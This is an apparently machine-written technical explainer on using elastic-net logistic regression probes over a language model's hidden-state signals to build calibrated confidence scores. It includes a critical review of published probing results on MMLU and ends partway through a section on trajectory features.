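# Sparse regression for combining many internal signals of a language model into one calibrated confidence score

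## Confidence scores, internal signals and the elastic net

A language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a particular answer is correct. A user can accept answers that score above some threshold and check the rest by hand. One way to get a score is to use the thousands to millions of intermediate numbers that the model computes while it answers. These numbers serve as internal signals, or features, of the answer. Sparse logistic regression, a standard statistical method, selects a few of these features and combines them into one probability, giving each a weight.

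The obvious alternative to a combined score is the probability that the model itself assigns to its output. For multiple-choice questions, the standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the probabilities from Anthropic's larger models matched their accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt listed the options by letter. Confidence in free text is harder to measure this way, because the probability of a whole sentence is a product over its tokens and falls with every extra or unusual word. In an example from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), the model OPT-6.7b assigned the false sentence "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability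 of the true but longer "H2O is water, which is essential for humans".

A language model answers a question, and a researcher records a list of internal signals x from that run and marks the answer right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). From many such pairs, the researcher fits a function that takes the signals from a new answer and returns p, an estimate of the probability that y = 1. A small classifier like this, fitted while the language model's own weights stay fixed, is called a probe. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup. There, x is the model's internal vector at or just before the end of the answer, and a second language model judges whether the answer agrees with the reference answer.

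### Where the signals come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, with a few dozen in a mid-sized model. At every token position, the model holds a vector called the hidden state, which passes from layer to layer. Each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to this vector. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It expands the hidden state into a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back to the original size. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

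Researchers have taken signals from several points along this route. Two sources are the coordinates of the hidden state and the entries of the expanded vector in the feed-forward block. Both are called "neurons" in the literature, so each use of the word needs a note saying which it means. A third option is to summarize each layer in a few numbers, such as how far the layer moved the hidden state, or how probable the chosen answer would be if the model had stopped at that layer. This gives a few dozen or a few hundred features, compared with a hundred thousand for neurons.

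Labels are scarce compared with a model's internal signals. OPT-6.7b has 32 layers with 4,096 hidden units each, which makes 131,072 hidden-state coordinates at a single token. Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 labelled sentences to study this model, so there are more than 21 coordinates for every label. Counting feed-forward units would raise the ratio further, since feed-forward blocks are usually several times wider than the hidden state. Collecting the signals takes almost no extra work because the model computes them anyway, but someone has to check whether an answer is true before it can be labelled. For a set of 245 sentences that the model had written itself, Azaria and Mitchell needed three human judges, who used web searches.

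Ordinary logistic regression fails when there are more features than labelled answers, because some combination of weights can generally separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly in the training data, even if only by chance. The fit then keeps improving as the weights grow. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) describes how the weights go to infinity and the fitted probabilities go to 0 or 1. These probabilities make very poor confidence scores because they imply complete certainty about every answer without evidence to justify it. A penalty on the size of the weights prevents this.

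### The penalised objective

Logistic regression multiplies each feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds an intercept b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)))

To choose the weights, one minimises the average log loss over the n labelled answers plus a penalty. The objective in scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, the user guide of a popular Python library, comes to this when every answer counts equally:

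−(1/n) Σᵢ ( yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ) + (1/(nC)) · ( ρ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ((1 − ρ)/2) Σⱼ wⱼ² )

Two settings control the penalty. C is an inverse strength, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The mixing ratio ρ runs from 0 to 1. The penalty uses only the sum of absolute weights at ρ = 1 (L1, or the lasso) and only the sum of squared weights at ρ = 0 (L2, or ridge). Values in between give an elastic net. Friedman and colleagues write the same penalty with a direct strength λ, which equals 1/(nC), where n is the number of labelled answers. Doubling n at a fixed C therefore halves the penalty relative to the average loss, so a value of C does not carry over from one dataset size to another.

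The definition of the mixing ratio alpha varies between papers. Friedman and colleagues define it so that 1 means pure L1, whereas in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005), which introduced the method, 1 means pure L2.

L1 and L2 penalties act differently on weights near zero. The slope of L2's squared penalty shrinks with the weight, so L2 barely pulls on a small weight and never quite brings it to zero. The slope of L1's absolute-value penalty stays constant as the weight shrinks. If moving a feature's weight away from zero would improve the fit by less than it increases the penalty, the best weight is exactly zero and the feature drops out. The features with nonzero weights are called the support. Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a leukaemia dataset of 3,571 gene measurements on 72 samples. L2 gave all 3,571 genes nonzero weights,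 L1 could select at most 72, one per sample, and the elastic net selected a number in between.

When features outnumber examples, L1 regression can select at most as many features as there are examples. Zou and Hastie count this limit among the method's defects, and the elastic net does not have it. The limit hardly matters for a probe with 6,000 labels, but a probe with 200 labels can use no more than 200 of the 131,072 coordinates, however many are informative.

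### One weight at a time

Software usually fits these models by coordinate descent, which means adjusting one weight while holding the others fixed, then moving on to the next, round and round until nothing changes. The update is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that the features are standardised (mean 0, variance 1) and uncorrelated, and that a quadratic curve approximates the loss, with curvature 1 for each weight. Let z be the raw weight, the value that the feature would get with no penalty. Friedman and colleagues give the penalised value as

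w = sign(z) · max(|z| − L1 strength, 0) / (1 + L2 strength)

where the L1 strength is λρ and the L2 strength is λ(1 − ρ). Take 0.10 for the L1 strength and 0.5 for the L2 strength. A raw weight of 0.30 loses 0.10, which leaves 0.20, and division by 1.5 brings it to 0.133. A raw weight of 0.08 is smaller than 0.10, so it becomes 0 and the feature is out.

| Raw weight | L1 alone (0.10) | L2 alone (0.5) | Both |
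|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.667 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.133 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.053 | 0 |

The two penalties happen to shrink a weight of 0.30 by the same amount. L2 shrinks larger weights more than L1 does, and L1 shrinks smaller weights more, until they reach zero.

Logistic regression has a smaller curvature than the 1 assumed in the textbook case. At each step, the algorithm makes a new quadratic approximation around the current fit, in which each answer counts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its current predicted probability. This factor is at most 0.25. If every p were 0.5, the raw weight of 0.30 would enter the numerator as 0.075, which is below the 0.10 threshold, so the weight would be set to zero. The same penalty strength therefore removes more features in logistic regression than the textbook case suggests.

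The best penalty strength, λ, isn't known beforehand. Friedman and colleagues start from the smallest λ at which every weight is zero and lower it in steps, typically 100, using each solution as the starting point for the next. The user then keeps the λ that does best on held-out answers. The features also need a common scale. Otherwise, a signal that varies between 0 and 0.001 is penalized far more than one that varies between 0 and 100, because it needs a much larger weight to have the same effect. In scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the only solver that handles the elastic net is saga, and its fast convergence also depends on features of roughly equal scale.

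The penalty normally excludes the intercept, and it should for a confidence score. An unpenalised intercept makes the average fitted probability equal to the share of correct answers in the training data, however much the penalty shrinks the other weights. In scikit-learn, liblinear, one of the two solvers that can fit an L1 penalty, also penalises the intercept, which the guide calls "bad".

### Two copies of the same signal

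Internal signals are usually correlated. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so the same coordinate often has nearly the same value at, for example, layers 20 and 21. L1 and the elastic net handle this correlation very differently.

In the extreme case of two identical features, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. If that sum should be 0.4, then weights of 0.4 and 0, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.2 and 0.2 all fit the data equally well and have the same L1 penalty of 0.4. The lasso objective is therefore the same for every such split, and the one the software returns depends on its starting point and order of updates. The sum of squares is 0.16 for the first split, 0.10 for the second and 0.08 for the third, so adding any amount of L2 penalty makes the equal split the unique optimum. Zou and Hastie prove that identical features get equal weights under any strictly convex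 penalty, which includes the elastic net but not the lasso. Their setting is linear regression, but the argument uses only the fact that predictions depend on the sum, so it also holds for logistic regression.

Zou and Hastie prove a bound on how much the elastic net's weights can differ for similar features. If two features have correlation r and weights of the same sign, the absolute difference between their weights, divided by the sum of the outcomes' absolute values, is at most √(2(1 − r)) / λ₂, where λ₂ is the L2 strength. The numerator is 0.14 when r = 0.99 and 1 when r = 0.5, so near-duplicates get nearly equal weights, while the weights of loosely related features can differ more. The lasso has no comparable guarantee, and can give two almost perfectly correlated features very different weights, one of them zero.

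How the weight is split between identical features doesn't affect the confidence score, so a user who only wants the probability can ignore it. But the split matters to someone who reads the support as a list of the neurons that encode correctness, since L1 may leave a neuron off that list only because it selected an identical one.

Sharing weight among correlated signals brings extra shrinkage, because the elastic net both subtracts from a weight and divides it. Zou and Hastie considered this a defect, so they called the plain version "naïve" and multiplied its weights by 1 + λ₂ afterwards. In the worked example, this correction turns 0.133 back into 0.20. Friedman and colleagues dropped the correction, and scikit-learn's objective doesn't include it. Shrunken weights pull every probability towards the average, but recalibration (fitting a one-variable map from the finished score to a probability)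 can partly undo this.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely confidence scores match observed accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the answers scored at 70% are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Halving every score from a well-calibrated probe would make it poorly calibrated but wouldn't change its discrimination, because the ranking would stay the same.

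Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. With nₖ answers in bin k, out of n in all,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

The choice of bins affects the result. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while others divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals.

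The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

and it responds to calibration and discrimination together. Lower is better for both of these measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and write s⁺ and s⁻ for their scores. Then

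AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

so that 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, asks what happens when a user keeps only the most confident answers. Sort the answers from highest score to lowest and let eₖ be the number of wrong ones among the top k. Then

AURC = (1/n) Σₖ eₖ/k

which is the error rate on the answers kept, averaged over every possible cut-off. Lower is better. Unlike AUROC it also depends on how often the model is right in the first place, so comparing AURC between a strong model and a weak one says little about their confidence scores.

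A score that always returns the model's overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but cannot rank answers. If the model gets 75% of its answers right, every answer receives 0.75, so they all fall in one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. Every pair of answers is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, and a user who keeps the "most confident" half can expect the same error rate as one who keeps them all.

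In a toy example, four answers receive confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and all are correct except the one at 0.6. The table compares these scores with a constant confidence of 0.75, using two ECE bins split at 0.5 and averaging over random orderings of tied answers.

| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.667 | 0.146 |
| Constant 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

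The constant scores better on ECE and even on the Brier score, but worse on both measures of ranking. A sparse probe becomes this same constant when the penalty is strong enough to set all its weights to zero, because only the intercept remains, and the intercept reproduces the accuracy on the training data. A low ECE alone is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found a useful signal.

### Probes before 2025

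The elastic net was used to select neurons before it was used for confidence scores. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) used it to find neurons that predict linguistic properties of words, such as part of speech. They studied LSTMs, a design that preceded the transformer, trained for translation and for language modelling, and treated each coordinate of the hidden state as a neuron. They fitted a logistic regression with L1 and L2 penalties and ranked the neurons by absolute weight. They chose the elastic net because they expected some properties to be represented by single neurons and others by groups of correlated neurons, and L1 alone would have kept only one neuron from each group.

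The ranking identified the more useful neurons, within limits. For English parts of speech in the translation network, the classifier reached 93.5% accuracy with all neurons. When the researchers set all but the top-ranked 10% to zero, accuracy was 69.8%, against 15.8% with only the bottom 10%. Retraining on the top 10% alone brought accuracy back to 89.1%, but retraining on even the bottom 10% reached 80.6%. The information was spread widely, and the top neurons were one good set among many. Dalvi and colleagues also kept both penalties very mild (0.00001 each) to protect accuracy, so they selected neurons mostly by rank rather than by which weights were exactly zero.

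Kadavath and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict their own correctness rather than grammar. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, used the share that was right as the label, and trained the model to predict it from the question alone. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". They added a new output to the model and fine-tuned the entire network along with it, rather than training a probe. On held-out trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter version was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151.

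On other tasks, good ranking did not always come with good calibration. The trivia-trained predictor ranked arithmetic problems well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042, so much of the original error was in the level of the scores rather than their order. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction task, the trivia-trained predictor gave uniformly low scores and had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get.

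Such a predictor may pick up how hard a question is rather than what the model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. On the trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On those that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's score did track its own knowledge, but the difference was only about six percentage points. The same doubt applies to every probe whose training labels come from a single model.

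Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier, SAPLMA, to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states, without changing the model. SAPLMA is a small neural network with three hidden layers, and its input is the 4,096 hidden-state values of one layer at the last token of a sentence. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, holding out each topic in turn. Accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b at its best layer, the 20th, and 83% for Llama 2 7B at its 16th. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether a statement was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54% accuracy, barely above guessing.

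The 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself were a harder test. With the classifier reading the 28th layer, the AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at the natural threshold of 0.5 was only 64%. The scores ranked the sentences decently but were too high to read as probabilities, so SAPLMA classed around 70% of the sentences as true when only 48.6% were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

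Azizian and colleagues recount that several groups later replaced the neural network with plain logistic regression on the same kind of hidden state and got similar performance. L1 and elastic-net penalties can therefore be applied directly. Researchers still disagreed about whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on another. Azaria and Mitchell's results across topics were encouraging, but accuracy fell by roughly 20% when Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with negated statements.

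Azaria and Mitchell listed combining several layers as future work, but two later papers still use one layer at a time. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reimplements SAPLMA, tries six layers and reports the best. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts SAPLMA to multiple-choice questions and picks the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data, which doesn't measure calibration.

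## Bayesian Linear Lens: an elastic net over neuron-level likelihoods

SAPLMA and its adaptations use one layer at a time. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, instead used an elastic net to select among signals from every layer. Before the regression, their method, the Bayesian Linear Lens, measures how well each change in the hidden state from one layer to the next fits the pattern seen in right answers and the pattern seen in wrong ones. In this section, a neuron is one coordinate of the hidden state.

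The experiments used MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and four open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Ministral-8B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. Each model answered with a letter, without writing out any reasoning, and the probe predicted whether that letter was right.

### From layer updates to likelihoods

Take one neuron at one layer, and let Δ be the amount by which that layer changes its value. A linear regression can predict Δ from the hidden state that the layer received. Ordinary regression returns a single predicted value. Bayesian regression starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with data, so each prediction is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The observed Δ can then be scored by how likely it was under that curve:

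log p(Δ) = −½ log(2πσ²) − (Δ − μ)² / (2σ²)

Dakhmouche and colleagues fitted two such models for each layer, one on questions that the language model had answered correctly and one on questions that it had got wrong. A new answer therefore has two log-likelihoods for each neuron. Either can serve as a feature, and so can the difference between them, the log-likelihood ratio:

r = log p_right(Δ) − log p_wrong(Δ)

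Suppose the right-answer model predicts a change of 0.2 and the wrong-answer model a change of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the actual change is 0.25, then r = (0.25² − 0.05²) / (2 × 0.3²) = 0.33, so the change was 1.4 times as likely under the right-answer model. If the actual change is 0.5, then r = −0.5, so the change was 1.6 times as likely under the wrong-answer model.

An unusual question may produce hidden states that fit both models badly, which makes both likelihoods low whether or not the answer is right. Taking the ratio of the two likelihoods cancels much of this effect.

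Bayes' rule offers a way to combine the ratios without any further fitting. If the neurons in a layer varied independently once the previous layer was known, the evidence from the whole path through the network would be the sum of the separate ratios. With n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones in the training data, and setting aside whatever the first layer already reveals, the probability p of a right answer would follow from

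log( p / (1 − p) ) = log(n₁/n₀) + Σⱼ rⱼ

This is a logistic regression with every weight fixed at 1. But the neurons' evidence overlaps heavily, so the sum would count the same evidence many times and push almost every probability close to 0 or 1. Fitting the weights with an elastic net can correct for this overlap.

Dakhmouche and colleagues tried several versions of the layer model. The "ridge" version is a Bayesian regression that estimates its penalty strength from the data. The "truncated" version is a regression with one setting, K, which they fixed at 16 for all four models without tuning. The simpler "density" version models the distribution of the values without a regression. As a control, they applied the same selection and fitting procedure to the raw neuron values.

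### From 126,976 candidates to one probability

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates. Each feature compares a layer with the one before it, so there are 31 × 4,096 = 126,976 candidates. Fitting an elastic net to all of them took too much computation, so Dakhmouche and colleagues kept the 100 with the highest ANOVA F-values.

An F-value measures how far apart a feature's averages are for right and wrong answers, relative to its spread within each group. With two groups it is

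F = (n₁n₀/n) · (m₁ − m₀)² / s²

where m₁ and m₀ are the two averages, s² is the variance within the groups and n = n₁ + n₀. A feature with no connection to correctness has an F of about 1 on average. If a model gets 70% of 14,000 questions right, a feature whose averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation has an F of about 29.

This filter removes most of the features, leaving 100 for roughly 11,200 training answers. Labels are then no longer scarce relative to the number of features, so sparse regression is no longer necessary. The elastic net can only remove more features from the remaining 100.

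Its penalty is also fairly mild. The search covered nine combinations of mixing ratio ρ (0.9, 0.7 and 0.5) and inverse strength C (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). With the strongest L1 penalty among them (ρ = 0.9, C = 0.01), standardised features and a language model that is right 70% of the time, a feature used alone would get a nonzero weight if its correlation with correctness exceeded about 0.02. Any feature that passes the filter should easily exceed that threshold, so the elastic net will mostly drop features whose information the others already supply.

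The F-value measures each feature on its own, so the filter can discard features that are useful only in combination. Suppose neuron A carries a useful signal plus some unrelated fluctuation, and neuron B carries only the fluctuation. Subtracting B from A would recover the signal, but the filter drops B because its F-value is near 1. The filter can also fill many of its 100 places with near-copies of one strong signal from adjacent layers. An elastic net with access to all the candidates could avoid both problems, but it would require much more computation.

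Dakhmouche and colleagues used nested cross-validation to choose the settings and measure performance on different questions. They divided the questions into five parts and held out each in turn for testing. They compared the nine combinations of settings by four-fold cross-validation within the other four parts. This takes 180 fits for each set of features, plus a final fit for each of the five test parts.

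A second logistic regression then combined the elastic net's score with MSP. It has only two inputs, so it needs no selection.

### Results on MMLU

The table gives AUROC for MSP, raw neurons and the ridge version's log-likelihood ratios. It shows the neurons and the ratios both alone and with MSP added by the second regression.

| Model | MSP | Raw neurons | Raw neurons + MSP | Ridge ratios | Ridge ratios + MSP |
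|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8089 | 0.8045 | 0.8112 | 0.8070 | 0.8119 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6498 | 0.8269 | 0.8289 | 0.8273 | 0.8291 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.7905 | 0.7888 | 0.7947 | 0.7895 | 0.7948 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.7430 | 0.7648 | 0.7694 | 0.7652 | 0.7700 |

The combined score improves most on MSP with Qwen3-8B, raising AUROC from 0.650 to 0.829. The gains of 0.027 on SmolLM3 and 0.003 on Llama are much smaller but statistically significant. On Ministral the gain is 0.004, less than half the standard deviation between folds, and none of the 20 variants Dakhmouche and colleagues tried on that model beat MSP significantly.

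The size of the gain depends mainly on how bad MSP is. Across the four models, MSP ranges from 0.650 to 0.809, while the combined score ranges only from 0.770 to 0.829. Qwen3-8B's internal signals separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as Llama's do, but its output probabilities do so far less well. The reason isn't clear, but the prompt format may be partly responsible, since the models received different prompts and Qwen3-8B had to put its answer letter in a structured field.

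On Llama and Ministral, the probe without MSP ranks answers slightly worse than MSP alone, and the small improvement comes only from using both. A developer who had to choose one would do better with MSP, which needs no training.

The Llama scores also overlap heavily with the MSP baseline. The ridge score has a correlation of 0.91 with MSP, so the two share about 83% of their variance, even though the elastic net never received MSP as an input. Some overlap is expected because the model computes its output probabilities from the final hidden state. On this model, the sparse probe seems to have mostly reconstructed MSP, which was already available without a probe.

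### Likelihoods against raw neurons

The raw-neuron results count against the Bayesian part of the method. With MSP added, ridge ratios beat raw neurons by 0.0007 on Llama, 0.0002 on Qwen3-8B, 0.0001 on Ministral and 0.0006 on SmolLM3. These differences are smaller than the variation in scores between folds, which is 0.002 to 0.01. On Llama, the ridge and raw-neuron scores have a correlation of 0.965. Nearly all the improvement over MSP therefore comes from giving hidden states to a regularised logistic regression, and the layer models contribute very little.

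The algebra suggests why. When the two layer models have the same σ, the log-likelihood ratio simplifies to

r = (μ_right − μ_wrong) · (Δ − (μ_right + μ_wrong)/2) / σ²

If the gap between the two predictions is about the same for every question, r is a weighted sum of hidden-state coordinates plus a constant, which logistic regression can learn from the raw values. The likelihoods add something new only when the gap changes from question to question, or when right and wrong answers differ in how much they vary. On MMLU, those differences seem to add less than 0.001 AUROC.

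They also require many weights to compute. If each regression uses all 4,096 coordinates of the previous layer, Llama needs 2 × 31 × 4,096² weights to produce the full set of candidates, or about 1.04 billion, roughly an eighth of the size of the language model. Even with only the 100 selected features, about 820,000 weights remain, while a raw-neuron probe needs at most 100 weights and an intercept.

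In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same simple linear probe on each of 19 kinds of features, using seven question-answering datasets and five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, more elaborate features did not consistently beat raw hidden states. Adding MSP or another output-based signal to the hidden states reliably improved the ranking, but joining the hidden states of all layers did not always help. Their probes were dense and their features did not include likelihood ratios, so this isn't a direct test of the Bayesian Linear Lens. But it makes it less likely that the small gap between ridge ratios and raw neurons is specific to MMLU.

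The likelihoods clearly perform better in one comparison. Besides using the hidden state of the generated answer token, Dakhmouche and colleagues tried averaging hidden states over the question tokens and the answer token. The AUROCs below are for the probe alone, using the ridge version of the layer models.

| Feature | Llama, answer token | Llama, average | Qwen3-8B, answer token | Qwen3-8B, average |
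|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 0.8045 | 0.7182 | 0.8269 | 0.7313 |
| Right-answer likelihood | 0.7728 | 0.8050 | 0.8056 | 0.8270 |
| Wrong-answer likelihood | 0.7872 | 0.8054 | 0.8084 | 0.8265 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 0.8070 | 0.8075 | 0.8273 | 0.8253 |

Averaging lowers the performance of raw neurons by almost 0.09 on Llama and almost 0.10 on Qwen3-8B, presumably because the tokens of a long question outweigh the one token that contains the answer. The ratios barely change. Dakhmouche and colleagues conclude that the answer token alone works better and that ratios beat separate likelihoods, but these figures support both claims only in part. The separate likelihoods improve with averaging, and the ratio then has little or no advantage over them. However, a user can read only the answer token, in which case raw neurons perform as well as any of the alternatives.

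Likelihood features might be worth using on unfamiliar questions. Srey and colleagues found that raw hidden states had a much smaller advantage when they tested probes on a different dataset from the one used in training. Some compressed features, such as the model's highest output probabilities, kept more of their performance. The five MMLU parts come from one benchmark and cover the same subjects, so cross-validation among them can't show whether likelihood ratios would also keep more of their performance on a new dataset.

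### ECE before and after recalibration

Dakhmouche and colleagues measured ECE twice: on the original scores, and after isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from score to probability.

| Model | MSP | MSP, recalibrated | Ridge ratios | Ridge ratios, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.093 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
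| SmolLM3-3B | 0.196 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.025 |

Before recalibration, the probe's ECE is roughly a third to an eighth of MSP's. This comparison favors the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled MMLU answers and MSP was trained on none. Raw neurons benefit from training in the same way, with an ECE of 0.029 to 0.038.

The advantage disappears when MSP is also fitted to labels, using isotonic regression. Recalibrated MSP has the lowest ECE of any score on Qwen3-8B, Ministral and SmolLM3, and the third lowest on Llama. One fitted curve on top of MSP is enough if the stated probabilities only need to be right on average.

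On Qwen3-8B, recalibrated MSP reaches 0.013, the best figure in the table, even though it ranks answers far worse than the probe. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so it cannot fix MSP's poor ranking (AUROC 0.650). But it can move uninformative scores towards the model's overall accuracy, and the result resembles the constant score in the earlier toy example.

The differences between the recalibrated scores are probably too small to matter. On one test part of about 2,800 questions, with ten equally filled bins and 70% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance. This chance level is lower for a score whose values fall mostly into a few bins, which may partly explain MSP's ECE of 0.013.

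### Whether the filter saw the test answers

The F-values depend on the labels, so the filter should run separately within each training set. If it runs once on all the data, it tends to select features that happen to fit the test labels, and the test result is too high. Dakhmouche and colleagues describe the filter as a pre-processing step that makes the elastic net computationally feasible. It is unclear from this description whether they repeated it for each fold.

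The error can be serious. An example in scikit-learn's *common pitfalls* uses 200 samples with 10,000 random features and random labels, so any classifier's expected accuracy is 50%. Selecting the best 25 features on all the data, including the test set, gives a test accuracy of 76%, compared with 50% when selecting them on the training data alone.

Real data can show the same bias. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, compared the two procedures on ten medical-imaging datasets with 51 to 768 samples each. Selecting features too early raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.15. The bias tended to be larger with fewer samples per feature (a correlation of −0.72), and it was especially high when features were selected with the lasso.

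MMLU has only 0.11 questions for every Llama feature, which is in the range where Demircioğlu found large biases. But the absolute number of questions also matters, because chance patterns weaken as data accumulates. Suppose all 126,976 features were pure noise and the model was right 70% of the time. With 200 questions, the hundredth-best feature would appear to separate right from wrong answers by about half a standard deviation. With 14,000 questions, this would fall to about 0.06 standard deviations. A hundred such features could still appear predictive when combined, but genuine signals would displace most of them.

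A leak also can't plausibly explain the main result, the 0.18 gain on Qwen3-8B. The same procedure, with the same number of questions, left the Llama probe slightly below MSP, and a leak large enough to produce the Qwen3-8B gain should have raised Llama's score too. However, even a slight leak could produce the gains of 0.003 and 0.004 on Llama and Ministral.

The layer models use the labels too, so they could also leak them. At 70% accuracy, MMLU would supply about 4,200 wrong answers, barely more than the 4,096 weights in a full regression. Without a strong prior, the wrong-answer model could nearly reproduce its training examples, and the ratios for those examples would reveal their labels. The AUROCs of around 0.8 are far below what such a leak would produce. Dakhmouche and colleagues also stored the likelihood features while running the language models on the test set, which suggests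 that they had already fitted the layer models on other questions.

### Adding MSP with a second regression

The final step has a flaw, though its effect is probably small. In each fold, Dakhmouche and colleagues trained the elastic net on the training questions, then trained the second regression on MSP and the elastic net's scores for those same questions. A fitted model usually does better on its own training data than on new data. MSP has no such advantage because it wasn't fitted to these labels. The elastic-net score therefore looks more reliable in the second regression's training data than it is on new questions, and the regression tends to give it too much weight.

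In an extreme case, the elastic net would memorise every training answer. The second regression would then put all its weight on the elastic net's score and none on MSP, even if that score were useless on new questions.

The standard remedy comes from stacking, which combines the outputs of several models with a further model. Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, describe the usual procedure, which splits the training data into parts and scores each part with models trained on the others, so that every score reaching the second stage comes from a model that has not seen that example. scikit-learn's *StackingClassifier* does this by default. Ting and Witten also found that the second stage should receive probabilities rather than yes-or-no predictions. With probabilities, their linear combination beat the best single model on nine of ten datasets and tied on the other.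 Dakhmouche and colleagues do pass on scores rather than yes-or-no predictions.

Using in-sample scores doesn't leak the test answers, because neither regression uses the held-out data. It is therefore more likely to make the reported AUROCs for the combination too low than too high. The Llama results may show this effect. Four of the 20 combined scores fall below MSP's 0.8089, even though the second regression could always match MSP's ranking by giving the probe no weight. The lowest, 0.8026, combines MSP with raw neurons averaged over the question and answer. Too much weight on a weak probe would produce this pattern, but the choice of objective could too, since logistic regression minimises log loss and the weights that do so need not give the best ranking.

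Fitting a second-stage map on a classifier's training scores also gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1, according to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide. With 100 features, a penalty and more than 11,000 training answers, the elastic net has little room to overfit, so the distortion on MMLU should be slight. A developer with only a few hundred labelled answers would get much worse distortion and should train the second regression on cross-validated scores.

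## Trajectory features: an elastic net over the geometry of layer updates

The Bayesian Linear Lens has to fit about a billion weights before it can measure whether a layer of Llama changed the hidden state in the way typical of right answers. Describing each change by its length and by how its direction compares with the others takes less computation. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi et al., ICML 2026) computes eleven such geometric features and passes them to an elastic net. The features come from fixed formulas, so they need no training. The regression also has only hundreds of candidates instead of 126,976, few enough for the elastic net to consider all of them together without a preliminary filter.

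### A path through the layers

Take the token position at which a model answers a multiple-choice question. Let uₖ be the vector that the feed-forward block of layer k adds to the hidden state there. The running sum of these vectors,

Sₖ = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

traces a path with one step per layer, which ends at S_end after the last layer. The hidden state itself follows a different path, because it also receives the output of the attention blocks and starts from the vector for the input token. The endpoint S_end is therefore the total feed-forward contribution, not the final hidden state.

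The features cover four aspects of the path. In the formulas, ‖u‖ is the length of the vector u, and cos(a, b) is the cosine of the angle between the vectors a and b. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Depth distribution concerns where in the network the path covers most of its length. The cumulative path fraction at layer k is the share of the total length covered so far:

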